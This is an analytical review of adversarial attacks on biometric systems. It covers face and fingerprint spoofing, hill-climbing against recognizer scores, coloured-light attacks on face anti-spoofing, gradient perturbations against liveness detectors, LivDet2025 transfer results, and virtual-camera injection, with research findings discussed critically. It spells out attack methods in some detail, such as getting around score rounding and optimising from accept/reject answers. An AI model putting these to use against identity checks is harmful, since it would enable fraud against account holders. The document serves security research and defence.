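For example, suppose t is 100, the attacker's own face matches badly, with a ratio of 1/20, and the fake fingerprint has a ratio of 10,000. The product is 500, which exceeds t, so the system accepts. The system has learned to treat such a good fingerprint score as near-proof of identity because ordinary impostors hardly ever produce one.

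Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic. Even so, the attacker in this simulation benefits from a mistake in a learned rule by copying a trait, without calculating anything. A rule designed with such attackers in mind could reduce the damage without a liveness test, and Russu lists secure ways of combining scores among the defences against spoofing.

### Fake fingers and spam filters

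According to Biggio and Roli, the first work in adversarial machine learning appeared in 2004 and concerned spam. Many papers date the field from 2014, when researchers reported that tiny changes to images could fool deep networks. In the spam work, researchers showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words, starting with those that carried the largest weights. The attack on a linear detector uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of words. Biggio and Roli add that even earlier, a team led by the Japanese cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto had misled fingerprint systems with fake fingers. This work belongs in the history because Biggio and Roli define the field by an adversary who manipulates the input to an automatic classifier, whatever the classifier and however visible the manipulation.

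Matsumoto (2002) had used similar language at the time in *Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies*, which argued that outsiders should test biometric systems for resistance to fraud as well as for accuracy. The team tested 11 fingerprint devices with five volunteers. They enrolled real and fake fingers, presented both kinds for verification, and counted acceptances in 100 attempts.

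Older fake fingers often fooled optical sensors but usually failed on capacitive ones, which detect ridges electrically. The team's new "gummy" fingers were closer to living fingers in moisture and electrical resistance. Matsumoto's *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers* reports that all 11 devices accepted them at "extremely high rates", including two whose specifications listed live-finger detection. Fakes made from prints left on glass also fooled devices. A different type of fake finger did as well on nine of the devices but failed on two optical ones that seemed to check colour.

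The experiment shows attackers adapting to what a sensor measures, but the team did not search for errors in a trained model. *Wild Patterns* gives it only one sentence and calls the spam research the first work in the field. The experiment is better evidence that the two fields share a way of thinking about attackers than that they study the same flaw.

Biggio and Roli's account of the later gradient attacks helps explain why the fields nevertheless looked separate. Biggio's group published such an attack in 2013 to learn how someone could evade a detector. The researchers behind the 2014 result wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, expecting obvious changes to the object or background, and found almost invisible ones.

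### Climbing the recognizer's score

Hill-climbing attacks are a closer link, because the attacker does optimise against a model. As Adler describes the method, the attacker submits several face images and keeps the one with the highest match score. The attacker then alters that image slightly, resubmits it and keeps the change if the score rises, repeating this until the score stops improving. This requires neither the victim's picture nor knowledge of the recognizer's internals, but the attacker must be able to submit arbitrary images and see their scores.

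Russu calls this gradient ascent with a numerical estimate of the gradient. If v is a pattern that the attacker can add to the image and h is a small amount of it, then

[s(x + hv) − s(x)] / h

estimates how steeply the score rises in the direction of v. Two queries measure what a white-box attacker would calculate from the model.

The method works only if the attacker makes suitable alterations; changing random pixels does not work. Adler added small amounts of the standard patterns that make up faces, and the researchers Uludag and Jain moved, added, replaced and deleted minutiae in fingerprints. With such alterations, the attacker learns something from every answer, whereas someone who tries one stranger's face after another needs about 1,000 attempts when the false match rate is 0.1%.

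Soutar and colleagues, who first suggested the attack, also proposed defending against it by rounding the system's scores to coarse steps, so that a small improvement would not show. Adler got around this in 2004 by altering one quarter of the image at a time and adding noise to the opposite quarter until the unrounded score lay just below the next step. A small improvement then pushed the score over the step and became visible. The attack still worked when each step corresponded to a 10% change in the rate of false acceptances.

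Designers of deep networks later tried a similar defence by hiding the gradients that attackers use. Biggio and Roli report that attackers easily got around it with surrogate models. Adler concluded that a system should either restrict which images people can submit or return only its decision. Russu doubts that returning only the decision is enough, because researchers have already reverse-engineered other classifiers from their decisions alone.

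These attacks predate the famous results on deep networks by about a decade, but they are not spoofs, because the images enter behind the sensor. Russu classes them as privacy attacks, since they recover a likeness of the victim that may later be used in a spoof. Adler's regenerated faces both matched the victim in the recognizer and gave a good visual impression of the victim. This is a difficulty for the view that spoofing and adversarial machine learning are separate, because a calculation against a model produced a copy of the victim's face.

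### Whether a shared threat model means a shared cure

One objection is that the framework is too broad. It describes spam and network intrusion as well as it describes masks, yet nobody expects a better spam filter to help detect a mask. Two attackers can have the same goal and enter at the same point but cause different errors, one about presence and the other about identity.

Biggio and Roli themselves divide attacks by how they can be fixed. Some inputs fall in a *blind spot*, a region where the model had few training examples and its answer is more or less arbitrary. Retraining on simulated attacks or rejecting unfamiliar inputs can help there. Other inputs have features that are indistinguishable from those of a different class. No learning algorithm can separate these using the same features, so the designer has to find new ones. A good photograph of the customer is this kind of input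 for the recognizer, so the bank needs a spoof detector.

This division does not match the one between copied and calculated attacks. The perfect fake fingerprint was a copy, but it succeeded because the rule for combining scores had a blind spot. The reverse happened in an experiment that Biggio and Roli report on a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognised 28 kinds of object. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs stopped only small calculated perturbations. Larger ones gave the image the features of the target object, though it still did not look like that object, and the remedy was to retrain the deeper network layers that computed the features. A designer choosing a repair therefore needs to know where an attack falls among the model's features, not just how the attacker made it.

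The framework also leads to predictions for which the separate view gives no particular reason. If strategy follows from knowledge, an impostor who learns about the spoof detector should stop making plain copies and look for an artefact x that solves

maximise s(x, T), subject to d(x) ≥ u.

The result would be partly copied and partly calculated. Error rates measured on earlier attacks should also prove too low for both spoof detectors and recognizers once attackers study them, because those rates hold only if future inputs resemble past ones. In 2013, Roli and colleagues predicted more specifically that attackers would start evading face recognition in video surveillance, and pointed to a project that designed make-up and hairstyles for this purpose. Sharif and colleagues demonstrated their dodging glasses three years later, although only in a laboratory.

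All these predictions assume an attacker who looks for the best available attack, but an impostor whose ordinary photograph is already accepted has no reason to compute a better one. In discussing game-theoretic defences, Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers may not pursue the objectives researchers assign them, and suggest checking the models against observed attacks.

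## The view that real attackers do not need gradients

Some researchers think most real attackers are in the position of that impostor, whose ordinary photograph already works. They argue that attackers want to get in with as little effort as possible, and that hiding a perturbation from people takes a lot of effort, because small changes are hard to find and hard to preserve through a printer and a camera. Hiding it is also pointless if nobody is watching. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most real access control systems are unattended. An attacker there has to fool only the sensors and models, with no guard to notice someone holding up a photograph under a coloured lamp.

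If an attempt costs c and has probability q of earning the attacker B, its expected gain is qB − c. Suppose access to an account is worth $1,000. A printed photograph costs $1 and works 90% of the time, while a calculated picture costs $200 in work and succeeds 95% of the time. The expected gain is $899 for the print and $750 for the calculated picture, so the attacker would choose the print. Spending the extra $199 would pay off only if it raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

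### Evidence from phishing and spam

The view takes its slogan from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues at universities and technology companies. Their evidence came from online security rather than biometrics. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

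They then looked at a commercial product that uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages, which it passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks, sometimes several on the same page. They had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Phishers have used such methods against text-reading software for decades.

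The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A well-calculated perturbation would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts or appear in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a page without asking the attacker. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The evidence has not changed much in at least one related field, network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a detector.

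Deployed systems also make calculation harder than laboratory models do. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a model examines the content of a post. Hill-climbing needs many queries and informative answers, but the automation check stops anyone from sending thousands of queries in a short time, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check caught them.

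Knowledge of the subject can replace much of the calculation. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors that returned a probability. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to build surrogate models, but to save queries they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The winning pair finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, who worked alone, finished in 12. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to human effort, although researchers often use it to measure how difficult an attack is.

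### Coloured light on a printed face

Cao and colleagues extended the argument to faces. Their attacker presents a printed portrait of the victim and shines coloured light on it. The resulting picture has to pass a spoof detector, an image-quality check and then the recognizer. The spoof detector was CDCN++, a widely used published network.

The attacker first chooses the colour on a computer. The simulation turns a picture grey and multiplies the grey values by three numbers, α = (r, g, b), to produce the red, green and blue channels. It also varies the brightness, angle, blur and other conditions at random, so that the colour will still work in front of a real camera. For each variation, the search assigns a penalty:

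- 1 if the spoof detector rejects the picture
- λ(1 − Q) if the spoof detector accepts it

Here Q is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate model, and λ sets how much quality matters. The best α has the lowest average penalty.

The detector returns only accept or reject, so a single answer does not show how close a picture came to passing. Averaging the answers over the variations gives a score for each colour. If the detector accepts 26 of 40 variations under one colour and 30 of 40 under another, the second colour is better. Particle swarm optimisation then adjusts a group of candidate colours, moving each towards the best colour it has reached and the best the group has reached. This supports Russu's doubt that hiding the detector's score is enough to stop an attacker from raising it.

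Searching for three numbers is much easier than searching for a change to every pixel. Without the random variations, Cao and colleagues' colour search needed 34 queries on average to fool the detector, while four rival methods needed at least 189 even though they could make equally large changes. With the variations, the colour search needed about 24,000 queries, and the rival methods never succeeded.

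For the physical test, Cao and colleagues photographed printed portraits with a phone and gave the photographs to the models. Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints fooled the spoof detector. Under coloured light, in the best arrangement they tried, 96% fooled it and 88% passed the whole chain. The paper's definition of the 88% figure is ambiguous. It may count only pictures that had already passed the first two stages, in which case at most about 84% of all attempts succeeded.

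This attack is cheap and visible, but it combines a copied face with a calculated change, which makes it an adversarial presentation attack. How much the calculation contributed is unclear, because Cao and colleagues give no success rate for the same prints under arbitrary colours. Their tests of defences suggest that colour alone accounts for much of the attack's success. When they hardened the detector in eight ways and tested each version on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures tinted with five random colours, most versions did little better than guessing.

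The search also repeatedly found similar colours. Cao and colleagues tested three of them as fixed settings, which fooled the detector between 42% and 95% of the time, depending on the colour and the arrangement. One person could therefore do the search and others could reuse the result.

Commercial products resisted the attack better. Cao and colleagues had too little access to search for colours that worked, so they took 500 photographs under random colours and tried them on two companies' spoof detectors, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. Commercial systems often require a picture that includes the area around the face, which exposes the edge of the paper, and one of the two often rejected photographs because of the coloured light before its spoof detector had examined the face. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on cloud image-recognition services also work less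 well than published success rates suggest. Still, at a 3.2% acceptance rate, an attacker with twenty independent tries would have a 48% chance of getting past the detector at least once, so a limit on attempts would be a simple defence.

### What people in the industry fear

Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The paper's text gives the number of respondents as 40, but its table adds up to 50, which fits the percentages. The table lists 39 algorithm or testing engineers, seven project or product managers, three general managers or their deputies, and one person with another job. Their fields included face recognition, financial technology and autonomous driving.

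Cao and colleagues showed the respondents examples of attacks with short descriptions and success rates. Some were *restricted* attacks, which keep every change small enough to escape notice, and others were *unrestricted*, such as patches and changes of colour. The researchers asked which kind would do more harm in the real world and which would be easier to carry out. Unrestricted attacks received 78% of the answers on harm and 98% on ease, and 96% considered the coloured light the easiest attack.

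All respondents named cheap equipment when asked what makes an attack threatening. More than 90% named simple equipment and the ability to produce many attacks quickly, while only 24% named a simple technical principle. Half said customers had already complained of adversarial attacks, and nobody chose the option that such attacks have almost no effect. More than half warned against underestimating restricted attacks.

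These answers are consistent with the argument from cost, but they are opinions about threats rather than counts of attacks. The respondents were also comparing the researchers' own attack with rival attacks, based on descriptions the researchers had chosen. Three of the seven authors work at Ping An Technology, a Chinese company, so they know the industry first-hand but also partly share its perspective. The customer complaints would have been the most useful evidence if Cao and colleagues had recorded what the attackers did.

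### A second face reflected in glass

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, dispense with calculation altogether. They adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century theatre trick in which the audience sees a reflection in a sheet of glass as a figure on the stage. In their version, the glass stands between the camera and the attacker and reflects a picture of the victim from a screen. The camera records a mixture:

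captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's face,

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects. The attacker needs neither a model nor any queries. If the attack worked on a living person, the system would make an error about identity, as it does with make-up.

To make the test easier to repeat, Fitzsimmons and Czajka showed pictures of 100 people on a laptop instead of using live attackers. With the reflection at full strength, three spoof detectors accepted between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames. Without the reflection, the frames were an ordinary replay attack, and the same detectors accepted between 89.75% and 95% of them. Adding the reflection left one detector's acceptance rate almost unchanged and lowered the other two by about 6 and 10 percentage points, so it made the attack slightly easier to detect.

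Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect their conclusions to hold for living subjects. But detectors that accept a laptop screen are too weak to show whether a good detector would pick up a reflection across a living face.

The recognizers rarely matched the mixture to the victim. The table shows the share of 8,482 frames that each recognizer accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| Recognizer | As the reflected person | As an uninvolved third person | As the person on the laptop |
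|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 34.6% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 42.8% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 43.1% |
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 26.0% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka call ArcFace the most vulnerable recognizer because, at a looser false match rate of 5%, it accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody else. Most of those frames matched an uninvolved third person. At 1%, it accepted 13.67% of frames, and none matched the reflected person. A match with a third person would not open the customer's bank account, and the reflection may not have caused it, since comparing a frame with 100 people at a false match rate of 1% should produce about one accidental match.

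The rates were low partly because the glass reflected only about 9% of the light, by the researchers' estimate. The formula then implies that the victim's picture must be about ten times as bright as the attacker's face to contribute equally. But an attacker may need only one accepted frame, and buffalo_l accepted at least one in 27 of the 100 videos.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as breaking the recognizer and the spoof detector simultaneously, but they do not report how many frames passed both. They tested the spoof detectors on a subset of the frames and reported the two sets of rates separately. For buffalo_l, at most 7.26% of all the frames could have passed both tests as the reflected person.

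The control results are better evidence for the argument from simplicity than the attack is. Three of the five recognizers matched every plain laptop picture to the right person, and the spoof detectors accepted at least 89.75% of these pictures. An impostor facing these models would do far better to leave out the glass and show the victim's face on a laptop.

### Crimes on record

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned.

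The one biometric crime among them took place in China, where a government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. The criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues do not specify whether the criminals showed the videos to a camera or fed them directly into the software. Making a deepfake requires machine learning, but nothing in the account suggests that the criminals optimized the videos against the tax office's own models.

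Neither this review nor the search of the incident database found a case in which a criminal had calculated a perturbation to attack a biometric system. This is some evidence that such crimes are rare, but both collections are small and include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Even when a bank discovers a fraudulent login, its records may contain only a picture of the customer, with no sign of how the attacker prepared it.

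### When the simple attack stops working

The better a spoof detector is at blocking plain copies, the more an attacker gains by calculating a picture instead. Suppose the printed photograph now works 7% of the time and the calculated picture 88%, as in the physical test with coloured light. With the same invented costs, the attacker can expect to gain $69 from the print and $680 from the calculated picture.

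Raff and colleagues advise most companies against paying for robust models now, but they accept that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest. They consider governments and banks especially exposed, because their attackers have large resources or can expect large rewards.

Calculating attacks can also become easier. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. Once somebody has built and shared such a tool, other attackers need little skill to use it, just as they could reuse the fixed colours. Inside knowledge can also leak. Raff and colleagues describe a face recognition service that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured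 web server.

An unattended door also helps an attacker who computes the attack. Raff and colleagues dismiss wearing a sticker with a computed pattern on a hat partly because it would draw attention, but that objection does not apply where nobody is watching. An attacker who does not need to hide can also make larger, more effective changes.

An attacker who avoids gradients can still search for a model's errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, and assumes that the strategy would otherwise resemble the gradient attack. The colour search used no gradients either. The claim that real attackers do not need gradients may be true of most attackers, but it does not show that they only make copies.

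For a defender, the question is whether robustness is worth its price. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that loses z in accuracy. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If a share p of inputs are attacks, and an error on an attack costs k times as much as any other error, the robust model is better when

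k·p·(A − z) > (1 − p)·z.

This leaves out the extra cost of training. With A at 95% and p at 1%, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy if a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the model may lose up to about 8.7 points.

The losses can be large. Cao and colleagues retrained their spoof detector on the colours that fooled it most. In simulation, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 85% against the detector and from 94% to 77% against the whole chain. On ordinary pictures, the detector also became worse at separating attacks from bona fide samples, dropping from 0.98 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A bank using the retrained detector would stop somewhat more of the coloured-light attacks, but it would have to let in more plain photographs or turn away more customers.

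## Can a liveness classifier be fooled by small changes to its input?

The coloured light in Cao and colleagues' experiment fooled a spoof detector by visibly changing the whole picture. Much smaller changes can also fool a detector if an attacker calculates them pixel by pixel and passes the image file straight to it. Researchers have shown this with fingerprints since 2019, and later with faces. The attacks' success rates range from almost 100% to almost zero, depending mainly on whether the attacker has the detector itself or only a substitute.

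### Why a spoof detector is an exposed target

A spoof detector classifies each image as either live or fake, so any change that makes it misclassify a fake produces the result the attacker wants. By contrast, a recognizer that distinguishes 2,622 people can misidentify an attacker as any of them, and nearly all of those errors are useless to someone who wants to be accepted as one particular customer.

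DeepFool, an attack that several of the experiments used, looks for the shortest route to that boundary. For a linear detector f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²,

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. In the earlier example, with 10,000 pixels, weights of ±0.01 and a score of −1, ‖w‖ is 1. The change therefore has length 1, or 0.01 for each pixel. For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient at the current image in place of w, takes the step and repeats until the answer changes.

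The evidence a spoof detector relies on is also faint. A good fake finger has the same ridges as the real one, so the detector has to look for traces of the copying. Fei, Xia and colleagues, in *Adversarial attacks on fingerprint liveness detection*, describe the noise from forgery as an important cue. Casula and colleagues covered parts of fingerprint images to see which pixels influenced one detector. Background pixels often did, especially when the detector classed an image as fake, probably because of specks of dirt around the print. An attacker who can edit the file can add or erase such cues by changing pixels slightly.

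Many designers of liveness detectors take a public network trained on everyday photographs and train it further on fingerprints or faces. The winner of the 2015 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) adapted a public network called VGG in this way. An attacker can use the same network and the competition's images to build a surrogate for the detector.

### From known to unknown fingerprint detectors

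Stefano Marrone and Carlo Sansone published the first such attack on fingerprint systems in 2019, according to Casula and colleagues. They altered images of fake fingerprints with the gradient-sign step, DeepFool and the one-pixel attack, which changes one or a few pixels. All three methods got fakes past complete systems with different scanners, though with varying success. The changes might not have fooled an expert, because they introduced distortions that are unusual in fingerprints.

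The Naples group later strengthened DeepFool by making it continue until the detector's confidence that the finger was live reached at least 70%, rather than stop as soon as the classification changed. Casula, Galli and colleagues (2023) report in *Fingerprint Presentation Attacks* that the new version succeeded at least 99% of the time. But this was a white-box attack on the group's own detector.

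In a broader comparison in 2020, Fei and colleagues attacked three detectors built on the public networks VGG19, AlexNet and MobileNet. The MobileNet detector examined small patches around the minutiae and combined their scores. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, a single gradient-sign step of ε = 0.12 succeeded 73% to 87% of the time on the 2015 competition images. Multi-step methods succeeded 95% to almost 100% of the time.

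These changes are small but not always tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.12 lets each pixel value change by up to about 31 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The multi-step methods used less than the limit allowed. When the change and the original image are both treated as vectors of pixel values, the length of the change averaged about 4% of the length of the image.

For the black-box tests, Fei and colleagues trained their own surrogates. They used the multi-step attack with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into each new step and tends to transfer better. They also tried a variant that adds random noise and small rotations during the calculation. Perturbations from a single surrogate fooled the three targets only 3% to 13% of the time. Perturbations from surrogates that combined three differently built branches succeeded 19% to 28% of the time against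 VGG19 and AlexNet, but only 5% to 10% against the MobileNet detector.

Simple changes to the finished image also weakened the attack. The table shows the momentum attack's success against VGG19.

| Change after the calculation | With the detector known | With a combined surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 22.0% |
| Horizontal flip | 92.1% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged, then restored to original size | 84.5% | 6.6% |
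| Rotated by up to 30° | 47.5% | 2.3% |
| Resized and rotated | 33.2% | 0.9% |

The noise-and-rotation variant did somewhat better, but its transfer success rate was still only 4.1% after resizing and rotation. An attacker who knows neither the detector nor how the system will process the image therefore has a much harder task than one with white-box access.

*On the transferability of adversarial perturbation attacks against fingerprint based authentication systems* (Marrone and Sansone, 2021) also studied transfer, using a surrogate very different from the target. According to Casula and colleagues, that work explains why the attacker needs a good surrogate. A weak detector is easy to mislead, so a change that barely gets past it may not affect a better one. For this reason, Casula and colleagues later continued the calculation until the surrogate gave the fake at least an 80% probability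 of being bona fide.

### The same weakness in face detectors

In *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked face anti-spoofing models trained on CelebA-Spoof, a public collection of 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people. Their main target, based on the public network ResNet-18, correctly classified 99.9% of ordinary images. A single gradient-sign step with ε = 0.06 succeeded 66% of the time, and a multi-step attack with ε = 0.1 succeeded 70% of the time.

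Yang and colleagues then trained two more networks against the detector. One generated the patterns that the detector associated with live faces, and the other those it associated with fakes. When they added these patterns to the images before calculating the gradient, the two success rates rose to 90% and 95%. The patterns worked 71% of the time even without a gradient step.

The patterns also indicate what the detector relied on. Evidence of a fake tended to appear as lines around the edge of the face, and evidence of a live face appeared mostly on the forehead. Texture was important too, since the success rate of a gradient-sign attack rose from 71% to 91% when Yang and colleagues used a texture filter to shape the patterns.

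Some designers try to make a detector harder to fool by also training it to estimate depth, since a face has relief and a flat print does not. When Yang and colleagues attacked only the depth estimate, the live-or-fake answer changed 0.4% of the time with an ordinary gradient step and 67% of the time with the added patterns. A network that estimates depth from a single colour picture still depends on pixels that an attacker can change.

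The face perturbations transferred well. Yang and colleagues calculated them on each of four networks and tested them on the other three. The targets' accuracy fell from at least 94% to between 23% and 81%, or to between 9% and 37% with the added patterns. In some cases, a perturbation from another network lowered accuracy more than one calculated on the target itself, so a single large step is evidently not the strongest white-box attack.

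However, the conditions favoured transfer, because all four networks were trained on the same dataset and ε was 0.2, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 51 of 255 steps. The accuracy figures also count live faces that the detector wrongly rejected, and those errors do not help an impostor.

### Three unknown detectors in LivDet2025

The 2025 fingerprint competition tested transfer more realistically, because the organisers attacked systems that other people had built. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's new Challenge 3, on adversarial robustness. The organisers acted as an attacker who assumes that the target uses deep neural networks but knows nothing else about it.

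The organisers used a VGG19 network as their surrogate and trained it further on fingerprints from the 2015 competition. They computed the perturbations with Auto-PGD, a multi-step gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and restarts several times. The attack could change each pixel by at most ε, and it searched for an image that the surrogate would score at 50 or more on a 0-to-100 liveness scale. The organisers then gave the images to the three competing detectors. They do not report ε, so it is unclear how visible the changes were.

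The challenge's test was digital. The organisers perturbed existing images of fake fingers and did not make new fakes from the results, so the altered images would enter at point 2, behind the sensor. The paper's abstract nevertheless says the challenge tested "adversarially-crafted presentation attack instruments", which would mean physical artefacts.

The three detectors came from two companies, JIIOV Technology and Dermalog, and a Brazilian university, UNIFESP. The table gives the results for seven sets of fakes, all captured on one scanner. The fakes in sets A to C were copied from the fingers of cooperating people, and those in sets D to G from prints left on phone screens. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the perturbation.

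| Set | Images counted | JIIOV, APCER | UNIFESP, APCER | Dermalog, APCER | Dermalog, not processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 604 of 680 | 8.44 → 0.00 | 4.47 → 0.66 | 1.32 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 70.86 |
| B | 376 of 660 | 18.62 → 32.71 | 28.19 → 6.12 | 1.06 → 0.00 | 6.65 → 88.03 |
| C | 564 of 641 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.48 → 1.60 | 3.55 → 0.00 | 2.66 → 80.50 |
| D | 441 of 650 | 58.73 → 71.88 | 29.71 → 3.40 | 51.70 → 0.00 | 19.05 → 33.11 |
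| E | 476 of 672 | 49.16 → 78.57 | 16.81 → 1.47 | 31.30 → 0.00 | 18.91 → 33.61 |
| F | 525 of 525 | 57.90 → 57.90 | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 57.52 → 57.52 |
| G | 493 of 670 | 30.63 → 78.09 | 26.77 → 1.22 | 23.94 → 0.00 | 17.44 → 35.29 |

Orrù and colleagues describe the counted images as successful attacks. They presumably mean attacks that succeeded on the surrogate, because they use the same count for all three targets.

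The attack transferred to JIIOV's detector on four sets. In set E, the detector accepted 234 of the 476 fakes before perturbation and 374 after, so the attack got at least 58% of the 242 originally rejected fakes through. In set G, it got at least 68% of the originally rejected fakes through. But in set A, the detector rejected all 51 of the fakes it had previously accepted once they were perturbed. The surrogate, attack method and target were the same in all these cases, so success also depended on the kind of fake.

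How often the attack fooled the surrogate was a poor guide to whether it would fool JIIOV's detector. The attack transferred to the detector on sets B, D, E and G, where it fooled the surrogate on 57% to 74% of the images, but not on sets A and C, where it fooled the surrogate on 88% to 89%.

UNIFESP's detector accepted fewer fakes after the attack than before it. Leaving out set F, it accepted 490 of 2,954 fakes (17%) before the attack and 64 (2%) after. The detector used pretrained networks, without further training, to extract features, which it passed to a conventional classifier. Orrù and colleagues suggest that VGG19's gradients were a poor match for this design. That would explain why the attack failed, but not why the detector rejected so many more fakes. Perhaps the perturbations added texture that the detector associates with fakes.

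Dermalog's detector first locates minutiae and then examines patches around them. After the perturbation, it failed to process up to 88% of the images in a set. Orrù and colleagues say the noise disrupted feature extraction and that this lowered APCER, because a fake the system fails to process is not accepted.

This explains only part of the fall. Before the attack, the detector accepted 228 fakes in set D and failed to process 84. After the attack, it accepted none and failed to process 146. Even if all 62 additional failures were fakes it had previously accepted, it must have processed the other 166 and classed them as attacks. So Dermalog's detector, like UNIFESP's, also became stricter about the images it could process.

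Orrù and colleagues conclude that transfer depends closely on a detector's architecture, and that JIIOV's transformer network was a better match for VGG19. With only one detector of each design, the test cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of the detectors' other differences. Shared training data alone does not explain the difference, since both JIIOV and UNIFESP used the 2015 images that the organisers used to train their surrogate. The competition also did not include random noise of the same size or perturbed images of real fingers. These would have shown whether the two stricter detectors were recognising fakes better or rejecting anything unusual.

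### Errors in the published results

The results for set F are almost certainly wrong and can't be used to judge the detectors' robustness. Every figure is identical before and after the attack for all three detectors, although the perturbation changed at least two detectors' results on every other set. The paper also lists 525 original images in this set when it reports the attack, but 670 when it describes the dataset. The organisers may have tested the unperturbed images twice.

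A second inconsistency affects the other sets. Orrù and colleagues state that they attacked only images that the target detectors had rejected. Every APCER before the attack should therefore be zero, but one is 58.73%. They probably selected the images using the surrogate instead. The 78.57% for set E includes fakes that JIIOV's detector would have accepted anyway, so it is not the attack's success rate. The perturbation added about 29 percentage points.

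The text also reports that JIIOV's APCER rose by 20 to 40 points for most materials, but in the published figures only set E is in that range. APCER rose by 47 points for set G and by 13 to 14 for sets B and D, and it fell or stayed the same for the other three. The text describes the material in sets A and F as hard to perturb, but set F is unreliable, and in set A the perturbation fooled the surrogate 89% of the time and stopped Dermalog's detector from processing 71% of the images.

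With set F left out, JIIOV's detector accepted 26% of the counted fakes before the attack and 41% after it. This is good evidence that a calculated change can transfer to an unknown product, even though the other two detectors accepted fewer fakes after the same attack. Orrù and colleagues call their attack relatively naive, and an attacker who combined several surrogates might do better.

### How an attacker gets behind the camera

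In all these experiments, the researchers could give the detector an image file directly. A person at a fingerprint scanner normally can't do this, because the channel between the sensor and the spoof detector is usually protected (Marrone and Sansone, 2021, *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain*).

Remote identity checks make it much easier for an attacker to access the classifier's input, because the person being checked uses their own camera and computer. Someone impersonating a bank customer, for example, can install a virtual camera, a program that the web browser treats as a real camera but that supplies whatever video the impostor chooses. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this attack. The impostor can send a prepared picture or video of the victim, or use a real camera and have software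 replace their face with the victim's as they move.

Better spoof detection may encourage injection attacks. Kévin Carta, the director of a testing laboratory, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness detectors easily recognise a screen in front of the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is the next simple attack, and it need not involve any gradients.

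Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, at an identity-check company in Kazakhstan, tried to detect the virtual camera instead of examining the face. Their web application requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate, then records the camera's response and how long it takes. A physical camera often needs time to adjust its hardware, while software can respond almost at once. In one example, the real camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual one for four of the six sizes requested.

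They trained and tested their models on 30,000 legitimate sessions and 2,812 attacks. The difficulty was avoiding false alarms.

| Virtual cameras accepted | Legitimate sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report noticeably better results with a larger dataset. Even so, they recommend a lenient setting and rely on other checks, including liveness detection, to catch the attacks that get through. They accept that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses, but think the effort would probably outweigh the benefit.

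### New standards for injected samples

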